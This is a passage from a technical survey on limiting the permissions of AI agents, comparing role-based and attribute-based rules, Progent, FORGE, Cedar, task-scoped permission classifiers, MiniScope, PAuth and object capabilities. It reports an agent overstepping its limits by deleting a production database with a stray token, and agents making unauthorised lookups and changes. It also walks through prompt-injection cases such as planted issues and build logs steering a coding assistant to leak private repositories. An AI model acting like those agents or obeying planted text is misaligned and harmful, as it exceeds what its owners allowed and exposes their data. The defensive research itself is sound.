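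An administrator could make the coding assistant's roles for reading private repositories and writing to public ones mutually exclusive. A static rule, which never assigns both roles to the same agent, would have stopped the Invariant Labs leak, because the leak required both. A dynamic rule, which only prevents both roles from being active at once, would be weaker. The agent could read a private file, switch from the private read role to the public write role, and publish what remained in the model's context. To prevent this, the rule would have to block the public write role until the private material had been cleared from the context. Either rule would also block some legitimate work, such as copying an approved fix from a private repository to a public one.

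Rules that forbid a user from holding certain roles together can miss conflicts. Colantonio and colleagues describe a case in which roles 1 and 2 are mutually exclusive, but role 3 has the same permissions as role 2, so a user can hold roles 1 and 3 and get the forbidden combination anyway. They proposed defining conflicts between business activities and using software to work out which roles conflict. At the company they studied, staff identified 437 conflicting pairs of activities, and IT specialists linked activities to permissions. From this, the method found about four million conflicting pairs of roles and 7,047 users, nearly 8% of all users, who could perform conflicting activities.

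Sandhu and colleagues point out that separation also fails if one person has two user identities. This is a particular concern with agents, which are easy to duplicate. One agent could read private repositories and send the text to another that writes to public ones, while each follows the rule for its own identity.

### Agent identities and outer limits

In July 2026, Microsoft recommended giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, instead of a shared key or a reused account. It advised building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, and keeping read and write permissions in separate roles. The agent would normally have a minimal role and activate a stronger one for a limited time when needed. Deleting or exporting data would require additional approval.

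With its own identity, the coding assistant would no longer act through the user's token. Its actions could be logged separately from the user's, and its owner could disable it without locking the user out. But a separate identity does not narrow access by itself. If the assistant had all 100 roles permanently active, it could do as much damage across the repositories as before.

Microsoft also describes how an agent's access tends to grow. A team gives the agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job involves only reading. Later the team wants it to fix the problems it finds, so they add more write access than they intended and do not revisit the decision. Roles that look reasonable separately can be dangerous together, so Microsoft advises checking their combined permissions. Microsoft sells identity-management products and gives no measurements of how well its advice works. But the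 growth it describes is plausible, since excess permissions were common in GitHub workflows.

Another design uses the role as an outer limit and narrows access for each step of a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent with a "DataReader" role. The system would reject a write operation even if the agent's plan included one. Each step would also receive only the tools it needs, so an agent calculating a total could not send an email until it reached the emailing step.

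In that proposal, the planner assigns the role, and a fixed list determines what each role permits. The planner cannot add permissions to "DataReader", but it may be able to choose a broader role. Del Rosario and colleagues have the agent plan before it reads outside material, which protects the initial choice of role from planted instructions. Task 3 requires a new plan after the agent has read the build log, so instructions planted in the log could influence the new choice. An administrator can set a firmer limit by choosing the role instead of leaving that choice to the planner.

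Kuhn and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for human users, in which additional rules can remove permissions from a role but never add any. Designing the roles may take months, but a reviewer can then see the maximum access each user could have. The owner of an unattended agent can do the same review before the agent starts, without predicting its steps.

It is hard to decide how broad the role should be. To complete Task 3 without interruption, the assistant needs a role that includes a repository nobody expected it to use. A role that covers arbitrary build repairs could need write access to all 50 repositories. It can still exclude operations that these repairs never need, such as deleting a repository, making a private one public or inviting collaborators. At PocketOS, a similar exclusion could have prevented the agent from deleting the production database through its own identity.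 But the agent used a stray token that the exclusion would not have restricted, so the owner would also have needed to keep that token out of the agent's reach.

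## Do rules about attributes and context fit agents better than roles?

A role that covers arbitrary build repairs lets the coding assistant write to all 50 repositories, even during a task that concerns only one. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can narrow this access because it decides each request when it arrives. Its rules compare attributes, which are named values such as "department = cardiology". *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, gives the example of a rule that lets every nurse practitioner in cardiology view the records of heart patients. When a new nurse practitioner joins, the hospital enters her job and department and doesn't have to change the rule or the records.

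Hu and colleagues say one of ABAC's main benefits is that a rule can admit people its author had never heard of. With an agent, the user is usually known, but nobody anticipated the task. The benefit carries over only if something can describe each new task as reliably as a personnel office describes a new nurse.

### One request, step by step

An ABAC rule can refer to the subject making the request, the object it concerns, the action and the environment, such as the time or the current threat level. Hu and colleagues treat an action like "read" as a fixed value with no attributes, while XACML, a standard language for such policies, lets actions have attributes too. XACML's approach suits agents better because a tool call has arguments, usually including the name of the repository, which a rule can treat as attributes of the action.

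Suppose that in Task 1 the planner calls a tool to list the open issues of a public repository named `game`. The *policy enforcement point*, software that intercepts the call, holds it until a decision arrives. The *policy decision point* evaluates the call against rules that administrators wrote and tested beforehand at a *policy administration point*. If it needs values that the call does not contain, such as whether `game` is private, it fetches them from *policy information points*, which here could include GitHub's own records. The enforcement point then forwards the call or refuses it. The language model takes no part in the decision, so planted text can change what the agent requests but not how the rules apply to the request.

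### One rule for 50 repositories

A short policy for the coding assistant could use two attributes of the task, its repository and its kind:

```
allow a request from the coding assistant if
    request.repository = task.repository
    and (request.action = read or task.kind = repair)
```

This rule replaces the 100 read and write roles. It resembles the role templates reader(x) and writer(x), except that the system looks up x at every request.

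| | task.repository | task.kind | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | `game` | summary | Read issues in `game` | Allow |
| Task 1, with a planted issue | `game` | summary | Read a private repository | Refuse |
| Task 2 | `shop` | repair | Write a fix to `shop` | Allow |
| Task 3 | `site` | repair | Read `payments`, where the fault is | Refuse |

The rule would have stopped the Invariant Labs leak. It also blocks Task 3, because the task attribute names the project whose build failed, but the fault is in another repository.

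The rule's protection therefore depends on who sets the task attribute. Hu and colleagues insist that people must not be able to alter their own security clearance, and for the same reason the planner should not set its own task attribute. If the planner fills in `task.repository`, an instruction hidden in an issue can cause it to enter the name of a private repository, and the rule will then allow the theft. The user or separate software could set the attribute instead, before the agent starts reading, as with switching on roles.

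None of these is enough to finish Task 3, because the name `payments` comes up only during the investigation. An administrator could add a rule that lets the assistant read any repository listed as a dependency of the failing project, meaning other code the project needs. The assistant could then find the fault without anyone naming the repository. However, the dependency list is normally a file inside the project, which the assistant may edit during a repair, so it could add a private repository to the list and then read it. Hu and colleagues warn against this, a subject changing an object's attributes to get a different decision. Using the list from the last version that a person approved would prevent this, but the assistant still could not reach faults outside the listed dependencies.

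### What attribute rules cost

Attributes help when many cases follow one pattern. One rule can cover 50 repositories because it treats them all alike. Exceptions make the policy grow, however, and Kuhn and colleagues note in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that a policy with n yes-or-no attributes may need up to 2<sup>n</sup> rules, the same worst case as for roles.

Attribute rules also make it harder to determine who can do what before anyone makes a request. Hu and colleagues explain that a resource's owner may have to simulate a request from every known subject to list everyone who can reach it. Working out one user's permissions can mean running a large set of rules in exactly the order the system applies them. The coding assistant could change one repository during any single repair and 50 over its working life, but neither number can be found in the policy's text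 because both depend on values that someone supplies later.

Both costs shrink under the arrangement that Kuhn and colleagues proposed, in which rules can only remove permissions from a role. Attributes that rarely change go into the roles, and the changeable ones into the rules. With ten yes-or-no attributes, four of them stable, this needs at most 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 roles and 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 rules, instead of up to 1,024 of either. If P is the set of permissions in the user's active roles and R is the set that the rules allow, the user receives

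P ∩ R,

or in words, only what both permit. During Task 1 the attribute rule would cut the assistant's broad repair role down to reading `game`, and a badly written rule could not take the assistant beyond that role.

Hu and colleagues also expect "unexpected but inevitable denials of access" when an organisation moves to ABAC. An employee who is denied access can phone someone, but an unattended agent has to stop, try another route or wait.

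### Five places to restrict an agent

Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can call from the actions it is authorised to take. A developer can restrict either, as well as what a call returns and what a helper agent may do.

| Where the restriction acts | A restriction for Task 1 | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Show the model only the two tools that read issues | Reading issues in all 50 repositories |
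| The call | Accept calls to those tools only while the task is open | The same, until the task closes |
| Its arguments | Require the repository to be `game` | Planted text in `game` reaches the model |
| The data returned | Remove suspicious text from issues before the model reads them | Planted text that the filter misses |
| The sub-agent | Give the issues to a helper agent that has no writing tools | The helper passes planted text to the main agent |

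Hiding the assistant's 16 write tools would leave 24 tools and up to 1,200 tool–repository pairs. Showing only the two issue-reading tools would leave 100 pairs, of which Task 1 needs two. To remove the other 98, the system has to check the repository argument.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a filter that hides tools from an agent unless a language model judges them necessary for the user's request. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.2% to 4.2%, but the agent's completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.0% to 72.4%. Such a filter can only remove a tool, which the task may need, or allow every use of it, including the attacker's.

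### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the arguments of a tool call as well as the tool's name. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions, which can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. For example, a rule might allow the agent to read issues only when the repository is `game`. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. When a call is blocked, the agent by default receives an error message with the reason and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments. A blocked call can also end the run or go to the user for a decision.

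A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a *narrowing* if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy refused. Any other change is an *expansion*, even if it removes more than it adds. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, checks for every tool whether some set of arguments would pass the new policy and fail the old one. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions for approval.

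Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account. Adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack expands the policy, which needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the system narrows the policy to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

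In Task 3, adding `payments` to the policy would count as an expansion. The set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, whatever the agent reads. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee *monotonic confinement*. It does not ensure that the initial policy was narrow or that the approver judges well.

In the latest version of the study, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB, with little loss of completed work. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it.

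These main results provide little evidence about monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion, simulating a careless user. The attack rate was low mostly because the model that wrote the policies seldom proposed what the attacker wanted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates depend on a model detecting malicious instructions in tool output. The solver addresses that objection only if a person or a stricter setting will refuse an expansion.

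Shi and colleagues also compared other settings on AgentDojo. Using the first policy alone, with no updates, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions was safer than approving them all, and a careful human reviewer reduced successful attacks to zero. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, which suggests that reviewers would have little to do. But the AgentDojo setup also allowed non-sensitive reading tools for every task, so an agent that found something new to read often needed no expansion. A coding assistant with 48 private repositories would probably request expansions more often, unless its owner also let it read all of them by default.

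### Rules about what happened earlier

Some calls are acceptable only after something else has happened. For example, an assistant may push its fix for Task 2 only after the new code has passed a security scan. The push's arguments don't show whether the scan took place, so a rule that checks each call separately can't enforce this requirement.

Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE that keeps a graph of earlier messages, tool calls, results and approvals, with links showing which events may have influenced which. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from stored facts. One example reads:

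```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

This rule blocks action a if a is a protected call and the record contains no approval for it. FORGE held back each push by the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor until scans had covered every recent edit. A similar rule could let the assistant read `payments` in Task 3 after the user approved that repository, without reopening access to the other 49.

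An approval can also expire with the session that obtained it. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of agents that look up drug labels to judge whether a medicine is linked to a health problem. Each agent had to obtain approval before its first lookup. When only the agents' instructions stated this requirement, they made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 trials. When FORGE enforced it, every unauthorised attempt was blocked, and the agents then requested approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, but the average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE, up from 59.4 seconds without it.

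History rules reduced autonomy much more on AgentDojo. FORGE's policy checked whether the user had asked for an action's effect and where the action's target came from. Adding this policy to a simple defence that repeats the user's request lowered successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. In simulated airline customer service, however, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5%, because it blocked actions that broke the airline's rules and the agents could then correct themselves. Progent's AgentDojo figures come from a different setup, with a higher attack rate before any defence, so they are not directly comparable with FORGE's.

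The airline had written its rules on cancellations and baggage before any customer called. AgentDojo's tasks are more varied, and FORGE needs its whole policy before the agent starts. Palumbo and colleagues chose this design so that enforcement wouldn't rely on a model that could make mistakes when writing policies. They accept that FORGE therefore can't adapt its policy to a task nobody foresaw. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that fixed rules suit an agent with a known job better than a general-purpose one.

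### Cedar at the gateway

Since March 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, has offered attribute rules for agents as a finished product (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). The rules are written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces them by blocking every call that no policy allows. Administrators can change the policies without changing the agent's code.

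Each tool becomes an action in Cedar, and a rule can add conditions on the caller and the call's inputs. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John process refunds below $500. Cedar reads John's name from a tag in his access token. A token tag could also hold the coding assistant's task attribute. The token's issuer would set the tag to `game`, and a rule would compare it with the repository in each call. The planner could not edit the tag, but Task 3 would need a new token halfway through.

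Cedar bases its decisions on less information than FORGE does. Palumbo and colleagues class Cedar with systems that rely mainly on identity, group membership and resource attributes, so a "scan before pushing" rule would need other software to track scans. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, conditions can use a tool's output only together with AWS's separate guardrails feature.

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. The PocketOS agent sent its delete command straight to Railway with a token it had found, so a policy on its approved tools would not have stopped it. FORGE also does not cover network connections that code opens outside the libraries FORGE monitors, and Progent's easiest setup, as a proxy, does not cover tools built into the agent. For web requests, FORGE can keep the credential away from the agent by adding it only after approving the call. If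 FORGE held the assistant's GitHub token, a script the assistant wrote could still contact GitHub, but without the token.

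## Can the permissions be worked out from the task description?

The attribute rule for the coding assistant works only if something fills in `task.repository` and `task.kind` before the agent starts. If a person has to do that for every request, the agent loses much of its autonomy. Software could instead read the request and predict which permissions the task needs.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues optimistically for this approach. Companies settled for role-based permissions because employees change tasks all day and nobody could reissue permissions each time. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so a program can compute the permissions when someone assigns it. Noyan concludes that in this one respect an agent is easier to govern than an employee. The argument shows that deciding permissions for each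 task now takes little effort, but it doesn't establish how often the decisions are right.

### Noyan's test on 600 tasks

Noyan had proposed the design under test in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. The agent receives a permission only if three layers all allow it:

- a role limit, fixed for each department
- a classifier, which predicts the needed permissions from the task description
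- a set of rules against dangerous combinations of permissions

The dataset contains 600 synthetic requests from six departments of an invented company. Each request is labeled with the smallest set of permissions it needs, drawn from 15 permissions such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan used 500 requests for training and 100 for testing.

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on a company's own computers. Noyan trained it for about 14 minutes. It outputs a confidence for each permission, and the system grants the permission if the confidence reaches a threshold, which can be higher for riskier permissions. Noyan compared the classifier with a simple method based on how often words appear and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from 2025 that received six worked examples.

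| | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency method | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |

Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real deployment: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. No threshold setting met both conditions. At the strictest setting, RoBERTa-large had a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lacked a needed permission. The loosest setting lowered Haiku's share of such tasks to 10%, but also lowered its precision to 0.697.

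Noyan measured exposure by giving each of the 15 permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, for a total of 31. Compared with granting every permission to every task, role limits alone reduced exposure by 27.9%, and role limits combined with the classifier reduced it by 84.4%. But in the combined system, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. An agent given 20 such tasks a day would lack a needed permission on four or five of them, and would then have to interrupt someone, find another way or give up.

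Almost all of the reduction came from the classifier, which removed 84.2% by itself. The role limits added 0.2 points, from two tasks in which they removed a permission the task needed. Role limits may still be worth having, because planted text cannot change them. The experiment could not show that benefit because all the test requests were legitimate.

The third layer made no difference when it ran after the trained classifier. Its rules remove one permission from a risky pair, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless company policy allows the department to use both. Noyan also tested the rules in a case where an attacker bypassed the classifier and the agent received every permission its role allowed. The rules reduced three departments' weighted permissions by 11.5–13.6%, but they blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions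 in the forbidden pair and were blocked only because the role included both. Noyan therefore recommends enforcing such rules while the agent works, when software can check whether the agent has already used the first permission when it tries the second.

### When removing permissions looks like success

The 84.4% figure can mislead because it counts every removed permission as a gain, even one the task needed, so a system that grants nothing would score 100%. Suppose the permissions have a total weight of 31, and a task needs permissions with a weight of 4. A system that removes only the unneeded permissions scores 27 out of 31, or 87%. If it also removes a needed permission of weight 2, its score rises to 94%, although the agent may no longer be able to finish the task.

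By Noyan's figures, even a perfect classifier could have removed no more than about 86% of the permission weight. The classifier on its own left an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which 0.53 was unneeded, so a perfect one would have had to leave at least the other 4.36. Its actual reduction of 84.4% is close to that limit, yet almost a quarter of the tasks lacked a permission they needed. Noyan therefore asks readers to consider the two rates together.

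The classifier's measured reduction also depends on the baseline. Granting all 15 permissions to every task is an easy baseline to beat, and Noyan calls role limits more realistic. Starting from role limits, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining weight.

An agent that lacks a permission may still find another way to do the task. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under strict company security rules, separates tasks that can still be done from those that can't. The researchers first run a known solution under the strictest rules. If that fails, they try to write one that complies. They class a task as "blocked by design" when the rules forbid an action that the task requires. Noyan compared lists of permissions without running an agent on the tasks, so the 23% may include some that an agent could still have finished.

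Surapani and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. They want researchers to report wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delays, as well as the share of attacks prevented. Noyan's study is more informative than most by that standard because it includes results unfavorable to its own design.

### Asking a model to write the permissions

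Noyan's classifier chooses from 15 fixed permissions. But a coding agent needs access to particular files, and nobody can train a classifier on every file name in advance. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write such permissions themselves. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 command-line tasks. For each task, the model sees the instruction and the computer's environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute.

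Human reviewers checked the list of permissions that each task needs. If N is that list and G is what the model grants, two kinds of error are possible:

- N \ G, the needed permissions that the model left out. The policy is *sufficient* if there are none.
- G \ N, the permissions granted without need. The policy is *tight* if there are few or none.

AuthBench also runs programs that check whether the agent can complete the task under the policy and whether an attack succeeds.

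Frontier models often made both errors in the same policy. For Task 2, such a policy might let the assistant edit the code of `shop` and read a file of stored passwords, but leave out the temporary folder that the build writes to. Adjusting how cautious the model is cannot correct both errors, because a more generous policy might include the folder but would probably expose more files, and a stricter one might protect the passwords but would probably break more of the build.

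Giving the models more time to reason made each one more consistent in its own kind of mistake, with some granting too many permissions and others too few. Yan and colleagues think this happens because the model has to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single answer. They had the models do these jobs separately, first working through the task step by step to list everything it might touch, then checking whether the task justified each entry and how sensitive it was. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

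The right permissions also depend on which agent does the task. As Xu notes, Yan and colleagues recognise that two agents may solve the same task in different ways and so need different files. Writing a policy from the instruction alone therefore requires guessing which way the agent will choose.

### Four designs that derive a policy

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, in which a policy generator writes a policy for each task using only the request, the documentation of the available tools and some context that the developer trusts. Separate software then checks each action against the policy by fixed rules. If it refuses an action, it gives the planner a reason, and the planner can propose something else or ask the user to confirm the refused one.

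For Task 1, the trusted context could include the names of the user's repositories but not the text of the issues. A planted issue could then mislead the agent without changing the policy. Progent, by contrast, can update its policy based on what the agent reads. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object to having a language model write policies at all, because it can misread even a trusted request and is not guaranteed to follow an instruction to grant the minimum.

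*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows the agent's tools again at every step. It first works out and verifies what the tools do from their code and records of their use, so it does not have to rely on descriptions that an attacker may have written. While the agent works, AgenTRIM filters the tools and checks each call against the state of the task. In Task 2, the assistant could have only reading tools while it looks for the fault, then receive a writing tool when it is ready to make the fix. On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgenTRIM substantially reduced successful attacks while task performance stayed high. Like any filter on tools, it does not limit which of the 50 repositories an available tool can reach, unless the check on each call also covers that.

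MiniScope starts from the agent's plan and calculates which OAuth scopes would allow it. Let x<sub>s</sub> be 1 if the system grants scope s and 0 if it doesn't. Let cost(s) be the number of operations that s allows, and S(i) the scopes that allow call i. MiniScope solves

minimise Σ<sub>s</sub> cost(s) × x<sub>s</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>s ∈ S(i)</sub> x<sub>s</sub> ≥ 1 for every call i in the plan,

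or in words, it finds the lowest-cost set of scopes that covers every call. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give this result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one scope that allows them. Where several smallest sets exist, the cost decides between them.

MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call. Zhu and colleagues tested it with synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and it added 1–6% to the running time. They also gave the same plans and lists of scopes to language models. The three commercial models, all from 2025, matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. Errors were more common on tasks that involved several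 applications.

The solver also found excess permissions in products already in use. OpenAI's Gmail connector for ChatGPT requested scopes covering 50 operations when its tools needed 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting email, although the connector offered only tools for reading it. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined. Removing this excess doesn't require predicting the user's task, because the connector's list of tools is fixed.

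MiniScope minimises permissions only for the plan it receives. If a planted instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, the solver will include a scope for deletion, and protection then depends on the user noticing the request. An attack that stays within a granted scope triggers no request. If the coding assistant's plan requires GitHub's `repo` scope, even the smallest set of permissions gives it access to all 50 repositories.

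PAuth limits the values in each call as well as the kind of operation. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. An OAuth scope can allow transfers, but it cannot express this amount, because nobody knows the balance until Citi reports it. Under PAuth, the process runs as follows:

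1. The user submits the task, and each bank's server independently works out a formula for the call it should receive. For Chase, this is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
2. Citi reports a balance of $400 in a signed record that also states where the number came from. The agent can carry this record but cannot alter it undetected.
3. Chase checks the agent's call against its formula and the signed record. It accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. A payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, goes to the user for explicit approval.

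A spending limit would be much looser. As Sharma and colleagues put it, a $500 limit doesn't mean that an agent asked to pay $100 may pay $499.

In their tests, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed values, substituted tools or skipped conditions. Of the legitimate tasks, 26 needed at least five calls, so checking each call would have been a burden for the user. The result is strong for tasks of this kind, but Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully. Each service also needs a language model to translate the request into a formula. Four models made no translation errors on the AgentDojo cases. On harder tasks, Sharma and colleagues expect errors to cause mostly unnecessary questions, because PAuth refuses whatever the formula does not cover.

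This method works less well for repairing software than for paying a bill, because nobody knows what the new code will be when the user asks for the fix in Task 2. GitHub could derive a formula that specifies the repository and allows any code changes within it, but that would permit harmful code as readily as a good repair.

A browser agent acts by clicking on pages and may never call a named tool. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts the web requests an agent sends and so covers actions that a check on tool calls may miss. This adds another translation step, because software then has to express the task's limits as rules about web requests. The more closely those requests correspond to what the user meant to allow, the more precisely the system can separate one action from another.

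### Vague and poisoned descriptions

A request such as "clean up my old repositories" does not specify which repositories are old or whether cleaning up includes deleting them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised changes by tool-using agents on tasks containing various traps. Under a version of the scoring that counted only changes visible to outsiders, the rate was 27.3% when the trap was an ambiguous request and 2.0% for the other traps. Those agents were carrying out tasks, not writing policies, but a model that derives permissions from an ambiguous request must also guess what the user meant. If it guesses wrongly, the policy will authorise the mistake.

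Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent restate its understanding of the task and let the user confirm it before work begins. This interrupts the user once and may catch a misunderstanding about deletion, but it cannot settle details that the user doesn't know either.

Strangers may also write part of a request. Zhu and colleagues note that users sometimes paste in web pages or messages without noticing the instructions they contain. The risk is greater if a company sets the coding assistant to start work whenever somebody opens an issue, because that person then writes the task description. An attacker could describe a plausible repair that requires reading several private repositories. Noyan accepts that the classifier would grant too much on a poisoned description, and none of the 600 requests tests this. Surapani and colleagues raise the same concern about PAuth, where someone could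 manipulate the prompt to request more than the user intended.

A limit based on the agent's role applies whatever the task description contains, but a general-purpose assistant needs a broad role. Conseca separates trusted from untrusted context, which protects the policy only if the request itself is trustworthy.

### Labels that cover too much

Even a perfect prediction can grant too much if the available permissions are coarse. In Noyan's test, a single permission, to read databases, accounted for 34% of the weighted excess that the classifier granted. It covers both a product list and a table of confidential customer records. Noyan argues that better classifiers will therefore bring little further improvement, and proposes splitting the permission by how sensitive the data are.

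One of Noyan's experiments supports this. When the decision about external email was based on a fixed list of approved recipients instead, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%. But coarse labels explain the excess permissions better than the missing ones, which were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15. Finer labels could make missing permissions more common, because the classifier would have more decisions to get right and fewer examples of each. For the coding assistant, replacing "read repositories" with 50 separate permissions would limit the damage from a planted issue, but the classifier would have to infer the right repository from the request.

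### A repository the request never mentions

In Task 3, even the most accurate reading of the request to repair `site` would not reveal that the fault is in `payments`. What happens next depends on how narrowly the system limited the assistant's permissions at the start.

| How the system set permissions | Open at the start | When the assistant tries to read `payments` |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier granted a general "read repositories" permission | All 50 repositories | The call succeeds |
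| MiniScope granted the `repo` scope | All 50 repositories | The call succeeds |
| Conseca wrote a policy that names only `site` | `site` | The planner receives a refusal with a reason |
| PAuth derived the expected calls from the request | Calls that the request implies | The user has to decide |

The first two policies let the assistant continue without interruption only because they don't limit it to one repository. An attacker who planted an instruction in the build log of `site` could use the same access to make the assistant read the other private repositories. The narrower policies prevent that, but the original request isn't enough to determine whether the attempt to read `payments` is an attack or the next step of the repair.

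As with attribute rules, a trusted list of the projects that `site` depends on could cover some of these cases. Noyan writes that the three-layer design is still limited for tasks whose scope grows over several steps. For such a task, permissions computed beforehand can cover investigating `site`, but the agent needs a later grant to access `payments`.

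## How do object capabilities confine a program, and can they confine a language model?

With roles, attribute rules and predicted policies, the coding assistant can name any repository, and the system then checks whether the assistant may use it. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, so a program without the reference cannot make a request to that resource. Someone still has to decide which references to hand over, but they can decide on each one when the work requires it.

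### How references spread

Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which describes a design for computers that many people use at once. Each computation has its own list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read but not write. The computation refers to an object by its position in the list, so it can't refer to one that isn't there. *Early Capability Architectures* lists the operations in this design, including one that copies a capability to a subordinate computation with specified rights and another that takes it back.

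In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) sets out the only ways a program can come to hold a reference to an object:

- *Initial conditions*: it held the reference when the system started.
- *Parenthood*: it created the object.
- *Endowment*: its creator gave it the reference at birth.
- *Introduction*: another program passed it the reference in a message.

An introduction can give B a reference to C only if some A already holds references to both B and C. Two groups of programs with no references between them can therefore never become connected. If the coding assistant starts with only a reference to `game`, no text it reads can give it access to `payments`.

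An *access list* is stored with a resource and records who may use it, and programs request the resource by name. In the table that Harrison and colleagues studied, an access list records one column and a capability list records one row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two behave differently once programs start running, even though they can look like the same information stored differently. An access list must name its subjects, and administrators can only keep track of fairly stable ones, so in practice they list user accounts. Every program that runs under an account then gets everything the account allows. A capability system can give each running program its own list, which for the assistant could mean a new list for every task.

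### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The story is true, with some details changed, and took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the language, so they had the compiler write to a file named STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.
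3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL.
4. A user gave BILL as the name of the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which saw the licence and allowed the write. The billing records were lost.

The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy* because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given file.

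Checking file names in the compiler would not have fixed this, because BILL was not the only sensitive file in SYSX and some users had a legitimate reason to send output there. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing explicitly between its own authority and the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two hats, and other resources besides files had access rules. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

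With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT, and the user would pass it a second reference for the debugging output. A user who cannot write to BILL has no writable reference to BILL to pass. The compiler needs no rule about BILL because it never opens the output file by name. Unix programs can do something similar with file descriptors, the numbers they use to refer to open files. In UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, a small launcher opens the debugging file and passes the compiler only the descriptor.

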